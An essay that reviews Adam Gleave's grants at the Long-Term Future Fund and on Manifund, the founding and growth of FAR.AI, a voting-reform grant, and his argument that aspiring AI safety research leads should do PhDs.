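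He expected students from a safety laboratory to save six months to a year after graduating, because they would already have read the literature and formed their own views. If a year of a young researcher's time costs $60,000, as Shimi's did, that saving is worth roughly $30,000 to $60,000 per graduate. The laboratory would have to produce four to seven graduates who stay in the field to cover $200,000, not counting any research they do as students. Krueger already had his post, so the grant could make the laboratory bigger or help it start sooner, but not all of its graduates can be credited to the grant.

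Gleave thought the largest benefit, though a less certain one, might be bringing new people into AI safety. A large fraction of the people in the field had come to it through effective altruism, and he saw this partly as a failure to reach the much larger number of AI researchers outside the movement. A professor can recruit students who have barely heard of AI safety and can change the minds of senior colleagues. This only works at a university that strong students want to attend. Gleave believed that most of the best academic AI research came from the top 20 or so universities, and he didn't want to fund safety laboratories indiscriminately. He would have been even more excited about Stanford or MIT.

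He also checked whether Krueger could use the money. He read a list of prospective students, several of whom looked strong, and asked a current student in the department about computing. There were only about two graphics processors per student, spread across many small machines, and the shortage limited what people could try.

The grant was unrestricted, so Krueger might spend it on a student the fund would have turned down. Gleave accepted this risk because good applicants often have competing offers with short deadlines, and a professor who can commit money immediately is more likely to recruit them. Krueger also had strong reason to choose well, and Gleave doubted that the fund would choose better.

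The managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to want to support Krueger too, so they agreed that the first $120,000 of anything SFF gave him would go back to the LTFF. If SFF gave him $150,000, for example, he would keep only $30,000 of it. A full refund would leave the LTFF paying $80,000 of the original $200,000. This arrangement shared costs more exactly than the "fair share" rule the LTFF had used for AI Impacts.

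Gleave's main doubt about the longer term was whether mentoring would still be scarce. More senior safety researchers were graduating and looking for faculty jobs, and growth in the number of PhD candidates seemed to be slowing. If supervisors became plentiful, one more laboratory would matter much less. He thought the grant "barely" cleared the bar if he counted only the years before that happened. Supervisors are still scarce in 2026, so this worry was unnecessary.

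Krasheninnikov is the other early sign. By the July 2021 report he was one of Krueger's students, and the LTFF thought well enough of him to support him directly. He is only one student, but he is the opposite of what Gleave feared unrestricted money might pay for.

### Shimi, Collman and the bar for working alone

Adam Shimi had finished a PhD in distributed computing in 2020 and was writing about AI alignment on his own. Gleave had three reasons to relax his usual bar for independent research. Shimi had already learned to do research, and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, was spending about an hour a week with him. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation but was having trouble finding one during the pandemic.

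Gleave also liked the work itself. Shimi had written a literature review on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and Gleave considered it a good example of research distillation. He wasn't sure such a small field needed much distillation, but he thought it could use a bit more. Shimi next wanted to define goal-directedness formally. Gleave doubted anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but he expected the attempts to expose assumptions researchers were making without noticing.

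Gleave's main concern was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations in total. One had appeared at a leading conference, but Gleave didn't know distributed computing well enough to judge the papers himself. Shimi's record in AI safety was also still short.

Before the end of 2021 the fund gave Shimi another $17,355, because money was tight and he thought he could get more done with a top-up. The fund said it was still excited about his research, so its doubt about his ability had at least not grown. He was still living on the fund's grants, and the top-up added 29% to the cost of supporting him until he found a job. Hubinger, who had stayed out of the vote on the first grant, evaluated the second. The December report has no recusal note for him, which is odd, since his work with Shimi had been one of the arguments for the first grant.

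After the earlier grants of $10,000 and $25,000 for his work on debate, Joe Collman received another $35,000 in July 2021. Bergal and colleagues published Gleave's reasons. Collman had found a new problem with debate as a safety method, although Gleave thought debate had more pressing ones. Collman had also proposed splitting each debater into separate agents and keeping one of them ignorant of certain facts, which he argued would lead to better outcomes. Gleave found this proposal promising after an interview, but he couldn't assess it fully because Collman had not written it up in detail.

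After several years of funding, Gleave would normally have wanted to see a record of finished projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk and might not produce results quickly. That decision is in tension with his statement to the forum seven months earlier that renewals had to meet a higher standard than first grants. Collman's grants got larger each time, while the doubt about his output became more explicit. But a strict rule would also have cut off a researcher making slow progress on a hard problem, which is hard to distinguish from no progress until there is something to read.

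Gleave promised to give more weight to concrete output next time. He left the fund at the start of 2022, so his colleagues would have to apply that standard to Collman. He set a similar condition for an anonymous researcher who received $14,125 to build a tool for examining parts of a neural network. He thought the idea was speculative but worth a three-month trial, and the fund could renew the grant if the results were good.

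### Voting reform and other grants outside AI

Two small grants from 2021 were for other dangers. Brad Saad, a philosopher, got $3,500 to study whether humanity might be living in a simulation that somebody could switch off. Nick Wilson, a professor of public health in New Zealand, got $27,000 to find islands that could survive a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war. Wilson's team had finished by the time the report came out, and found that some places could probably feed themselves, but that food alone would not keep a technological society going if trade collapsed.

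Gleave explained in much more detail a $50,000 grant to the Center for Election Science (CES), which campaigned for approval voting in the United States. Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose 40 of 100 voters support an extreme candidate and the other 60 split 35 to 25 between two moderates. If each person has one vote, the extreme candidate wins with 40. Under approval voting, if at least six of the 25 also vote for the more popular moderate, that moderate wins with at least 41 votes.

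The fund had already given CES $50,000 in 2020, in a grant Matt Wage wrote up. Gleave was unsure whether approval voting was better than ranked-choice voting, which has a longer record in real elections, but he thought both were much better than the usual system. He expected approval voting to favour candidates with broad appeal and so make politics more stable, though he wondered whether an occasional extreme winner might usefully shake up a government.

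CES had won ballot measures in Fargo and St. Louis at a cost of about $10 per voter. At that price, $50,000 would bring approval voting to roughly 5,000 voters, which is hard to justify for a fund concerned with humanity's whole future. Gleave acknowledged that most local governments matter little in the long term, but he hoped that success in cities would lead new international institutions or other countries to adopt the system. He was confident that CES could win in more cities and thought it might eventually change how states elect members of Congress. He doubted that it could affect presidential elections, since approval voting gives the same result as ordinary voting when there are only two serious candidates.

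In the comments, a CES representative objected to the write-up. The fund had accidentally published an old draft, which it replaced, but Gleave still disagreed with CES about presidential elections and cost. He admitted the $10 figure counted the whole CES budget, including long-term projects. But he suspected CES had started with the easiest cities, so the next ones could cost more. The representative accepted this as a fair reply.

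CES launched its next big-city campaign in Seattle in November 2021 and lost to a rival proposal a year later (The Fulcrum, *What's next for approval voting?*). In April 2025 North Dakota banned both approval and ranked-choice voting, which ended the system CES had won in Fargo (Marshall Independent, *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system*, 2025). St. Louis used approval voting again that year. In September 2026 the CES board voted to dissolve the organisation and pass parts of its work to other groups (Independent Political Report, *Approval Voting Group Center for Election Science to End Operations*, 2026).

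So Gleave was too confident about local victories, the part he found easiest. He doubted whether they would lead to anything larger, but did not mention that a state legislature could cancel them. The fund's money had little effect on the outcome. By August 2022 CES had received $100,000 from EA Funds and more than $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Election Science* page.

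A more basic objection to the grant comes from Larks, a forum member who commented on *Fixing the Bottleneck Behind Every EA Cause* (2025), the Center for Election Science's (CES) review of its year. Future generations, animals and foreigners can't vote, so a government that follows its voters more closely may treat these groups worse. Larks's example was Britain's foreign aid target, which voters had never much liked. CES replied that less divided governments are better at sticking to long-term policies on problems such as pandemics. Gleave had made a similar argument about stability, but neither he nor CES had much evidence that the benefit would outweigh the harm Larks described.

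Approval voting could still be adopted for congressional elections, though another group is now pursuing this. California Approves, in *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), proposed approval voting for the state's primaries, including those for Congress. Its main example is the June 2026 primary for governor, in which 61 candidates ran and the two who advanced had 28% and 24.6% of the vote. The campaign got permission to start collecting signatures in November and needs 546,651 of them, according to Winger (2026), in *California Initiative for Approval Voting*.

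## From the fund to FAR.AI, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021, while Gleave was still voting on LTFF grants, the organisation he now runs received its first known funding. Open Philanthropy gave the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) $425,800 so that Ethan Perez, another AI safety researcher, could hire and supervise four engineers to study misalignment in language models, where a model does something other than what people want. Open Philanthropy later added $463,693 over 18 months, again for work led by Perez. Gleave left the LTFF in January 2022, about three months after the first grant, but it isn't clear what he was doing for FAR that early.

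### Engineers on loan

The founders of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) announced it in July 2022. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to support them and no way to recruit. They had also noticed that many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a way into the field. FAR would hire such people as engineers and communications staff and lend them to researchers who already had a plan.

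Perez, Gleave and two PhD students, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, led FAR. At first, its staff worked mainly on the four leaders' projects, but FAR was also trying out the same arrangement with two university laboratories. One was David Krueger's new group at Cambridge, which the LTFF had backed a year earlier.

FAR's help was free at first, and it planned to charge heavy users at cost later. It compared itself with BERI, a nonprofit that handles operations for university research groups. BERI mostly hired people its partners asked for, while FAR recruited, trained and managed its own team. If researchers wanted more help than FAR could give, it would favour the projects it found most promising. This is close to grantmaking, except that FAR gave out engineers' time instead of money.

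### Research of its own

FAR soon moved away from this model. Open Philanthropy gave it $625,000 in December 2022 and, in *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, described FAR's work as incubating and accelerating research agendas. A year later, in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organisation said it did most of its research in-house. It chose projects that were too large for one academic or independent researcher and didn't suit the interests of companies. It tried several at once and expanded the ones that went well.

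One early project looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Gleave recalled in a forum comment that about half the people who gave him their opinion thought he was very unlikely to find one, while the other half thought KataGo so obviously had one that it wasn't worth demonstrating. After the team patched an early, trivial weakness, its attacking program made no progress against the stronger KataGo. The team considered cancelling the training run but let it continue because some processors were idle. A few days later the attacking program started winning. A researcher working alone and paying for every hour of computing might well have stopped the run before then.

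FAR.AI also opened FAR.Labs, a co-working space in Berkeley, in March 2023. By December it had about 40 members, mostly from four organisations. That month, FAR.AI ran a workshop in New Orleans for 140 machine learning researchers, just before a major conference in the field. FAR.AI continued its original model on a smaller scale, with $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor.

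FAR.AI has grown much faster than the 10–30% a year that Gleave had thought most safety organisations could manage. It grew from six full-time-equivalent staff in July 2022 to 11.5 in December 2023, or about 58% a year. It had five technical staff then and 15 researchers by January 2026, an increase of about 69% a year. High percentages are easier to reach from a small base, and in 2023 FAR.AI was especially keen to hire senior people, who need less mentoring. Even so, his 2020 limit looks too low for a young organisation with money, which is roughly what Ozzie Gooen had told him at the time.

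### Size and money in 2026

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced plans to have more than 30 researchers within a year, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. Its current description of itself, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists Gleave as chief executive but gives no headcount, so it is unclear whether the expansion has happened on schedule. The organisation now puts more emphasis on getting developers and governments to use its research. In February 2026, according to FAR.AI staff, the European Commission's AI Office chose it to lead work on preventing people from using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

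The January announcement described the $30 million as coming from a diverse group of funders, including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's record, shows a single September 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy of $28.675 million over three years. If the total was close to $30 million, that grant made up about 95% of it.

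Gleave had complained about this situation in another forum comment, writing that most of the field's money came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy and that this was "not a healthy dynamic", even though he thought Open Philanthropy handled its power well. At the LTFF he had defended the "fair share" rule partly because it pushed organisations to find several sources of income. FAR.AI has several, but it would be in serious trouble if it lost the largest.

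FAR.AI also makes grants to academics and independent researchers from a separate $12 million that Open Philanthropy provided, about a third of what the LTFF granted in its lifetime. Unlike the LTFF, FAR.AI doesn't take open applications. It says on its *Grantmaking* page that it has little capacity for evaluation, so it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. Nominations should reduce the adverse selection that Gleave had worried about among PhD applicants, but they also favour people who already know an expert. All four grants on the page went to university researchers. One of them, Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, is studying data poisoning and other attacks on AI systems.

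### How much came from the fund?

Gleave doesn't seem to have said publicly that his work at the LTFF led to FAR.AI. The founding announcement doesn't mention the fund, and his Manifund profile lists it as grantmaking experience without connecting it to FAR.AI. Any influence has to be inferred from similarities between what he wrote as a fund manager and what FAR.AI did, and most of those similarities have other possible explanations.

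| Gleave's view at the fund | What FAR.AI did | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most people do better research with mentors and colleagues | Put junior staff to work with established researchers | Its four leaders needed staff for their own projects |
| Employers avoid untested people, who need a chance to prove themselves | Offered engineers contracts of 6–12 months | Its legal arrangements ruled out direct hires |
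| Organisations grow too slowly to absorb newcomers | Started a new organisation and shared its office | Funding was plentiful in 2022 |
| Academic incentives leave useful work undone | Took on projects that suited neither academics nor companies | He had seen those incentives as a PhD student |
| AI safety should recruit beyond effective altruism | Ran workshops for machine learning researchers | He already worked among them at CHAI |

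The short contracts are the least convincing parallel. They resemble the LTFF's trial grants, but FAR explained in *Operations Manager*, a 2022 job advertisement, that the charity hosting it could not legally make direct hires on its behalf. The shortage of first jobs is a closer match, because Gleave had described it in December 2020, before FAR existed. But Linda Linsefors and Asya Bergal had described it in the same discussion, so he didn't need to read applications to know about it.

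The LTFF grant most like FAR.AI's first service was for a research engineer at CHAI, and Gleave took no part in that decision. He could have learned how useful an engineer is to an academic group by working in such a group. Working for the fund probably led him to spell out beliefs that he later acted on at FAR.AI, but there is little evidence that he got those beliefs from the fund.

FAR.AI doesn't name the LTFF among its main funders. There is no public sign that the fund gave it a grant, or of how the fund would have handled the conflict of interest. A small grant could have gone unreported, since the fund made public reporting optional for grantees in 2021.

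### Grants on his own authority

The connection is explicit in the grants Gleave has made through Manifund. The platform gives each regrantor a budget from donors, lets them choose grants independently, and publishes the reasons for each one. These write-ups are better evidence of Gleave's own judgement than the LTFF's payout reports, because he didn't have to persuade a committee.

Gleave spent his Manifund regranting budgets slowly. He received $400,000 in 2023 and granted $35,530 before the rest went back in 2024. He then received a new budget of $225,000. His profile shows seven grants worth $137,632 by about autumn 2024, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists none from him between April 2025 and June 2026. His belief that most projects don't help may explain the slow pace, as may the demands of running FAR.AI.

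In 2023 he paid Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,530 for six weeks' work on an introduction to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that some researchers hope will explain how neural networks generalise from their training data. Gleave had liked research distillation at the LTFF, and he thought a good review would save many people time. He was much less sure about the theory, and said the grant was "definitely not" an endorsement. He wrote that grand theories of deep learning appear now and again and rarely work out, and that this one had existed for decades before the field took an interest. Better understanding might also speed up AI development in general.

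The pay came to $91,260 a year. Gleave accepted it, but said he would generally pay independent researchers less than staff at AI safety organisations, because he expected people to get much more done where they had mentors. He was by then hiring for FAR.AI, and high pay for working alone would have made its vacancies less attractive. However, he had held the same view of mentoring in 2020, before he was hiring.

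His next grant, around the end of 2023, put this into practice. Can Rager received $25,000 to look for "circuits", the parts of a neural network that together carry out some function. Earlier work had described circuits in terms of individual neurons, which often represent several things at once. Rager would instead use sparse autoencoders to describe circuits in terms of features. Gleave called the project an obvious next step that nobody else seemed to be taking, the same justification he had given for funding AI Impacts.

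He based Rager's stipend on the going rate for junior independent research, $6,000–9,000 a month "based on previous LTFF grants". He chose the upper end because Rager might have to pay for an office and would spend some time in the expensive Bay Area. The range comes to $72,000–108,000 a year, while FAR.AI paid its research engineers $80,000–175,000. The midpoint of the LTFF range is about 29% below the midpoint of FAR.AI's.

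Timaeus received $50,000 in mid-2024. The research group uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a network during training. Gleave was impressed by the team and how quickly it had produced research, but he had not examined the research in depth and didn't want other donors to defer to him on it. He also doubted this kind of theory enough to want more evidence than usual. If the theory proved unproductive, he expected the team to notice and move on to something better.

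### His ties, and what the money bought

Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month and that its founder, Jesse Hoogland, worked from FAR.Labs. FAR.AI might earn a little more rent if Timaeus grew. On the page for Timaeus' project, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Manifund's Austin Chen replied that regrantors could have conflicts of interest if they declared them, and that Manifund would very likely support a grant from Gleave to FAR.AI itself. At the LTFF, by contrast, Gleave had to leave the discussion when CHAI applied.

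He disclosed some tie in four of the seven grants, and those four made up 63% of the money. Farrugia-Roberts had been his intern at CHAI, for example, and Rager might rent a desk at FAR.Labs. Some of these ties are slight, and people usually know more about the researchers they work with. But a regrantor has no colleagues to catch a mistake, so donors depend almost entirely on his candour.

The circuits grant was the clearest success. Marks, Rager and colleagues presented the resulting paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, as a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Rager has said the paper influenced work across the field.

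Farrugia-Roberts reported that he had only sketched the review and considered that part of the project a failure. During the six weeks he also replicated an experiment that became the basis of a paper with Timaeus researchers. The grant supported him between two paid positions, and he went straight on to work in Krueger's laboratory. By Gleave's standard for independent research, the grant worked as a bridge, even though it didn't produce the work Gleave had funded.

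Timaeus had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, most of it from Gleave. Hoogland wrote in a final update in August 2026 that the group never started one of its four projects and didn't build the detector for hidden "backdoor" behaviour proposed in another, though some of the ideas led to papers that had other funding. Timaeus has since merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents this as a triumph for its programme, but the credit there belongs to four other regrantors who gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Gleave's grant came after Timaeus had raised $800,000.

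### The case for a PhD

Gleave returned to his advice on careers in March 2024 with *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a post that Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan drafted from conversations with him. He argued that a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads, able to generate research ideas and decide which are worth pursuing. He thought most other jobs in AI safety didn't need one.

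His main reason was faster feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced supervisor can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising. Over five years, a student with weekly meetings gets around 250 opinions, compared with about ten results from testing each idea alone. The opinions are less reliable than results, but students can also learn the supervisor's reasoning. He thought most people needed at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Adam Shimi, whom he had helped fund in 2021, was getting about twice that.

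Gleave also thought that engineers who carry out other people's ideas don't usually learn to develop their own. FAR had offered that kind of job in 2022. This was consistent with his view, because he considered such work a good way to spend a year or two before a PhD, but FAR's first model could therefore address only part of the shortage of senior researchers.

One commenter objected that many PhD programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD without an honest and capable supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid dishonest or incapable supervisors. But he said even an ordinary PhD teaches habits, such as repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty, that he often found missing from safety research by people without that training. He said most students he had seen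 with flawed supervisors had still become good researchers, though he conceded that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anyway.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues the opposite, noting that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degrees. Its author agrees with Gleave that a great mentor is important, but thinks the three to seven years a PhD takes are hard to justify if transformative AI may arrive soon.

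Gleave had written that with ten years to go, a student could train for five and still contribute for five. A commenter pointed out that "within ten years" could also mean next year. Another replied that a PhD might still be worthwhile if it made someone's research three times as good. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and that research during the PhD contributes nothing to safety. Someone who starts work now has five useful years on average, while someone who first spends five years on a PhD has one and a quarter. The PhD would have to make the research four times as good to make up for the lost time, so three times wouldn't be enough. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, twice as good would be enough. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the PhD years contribute nothing, which another commenter rejected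 because students who work on AI safety during the PhD lose much less time.
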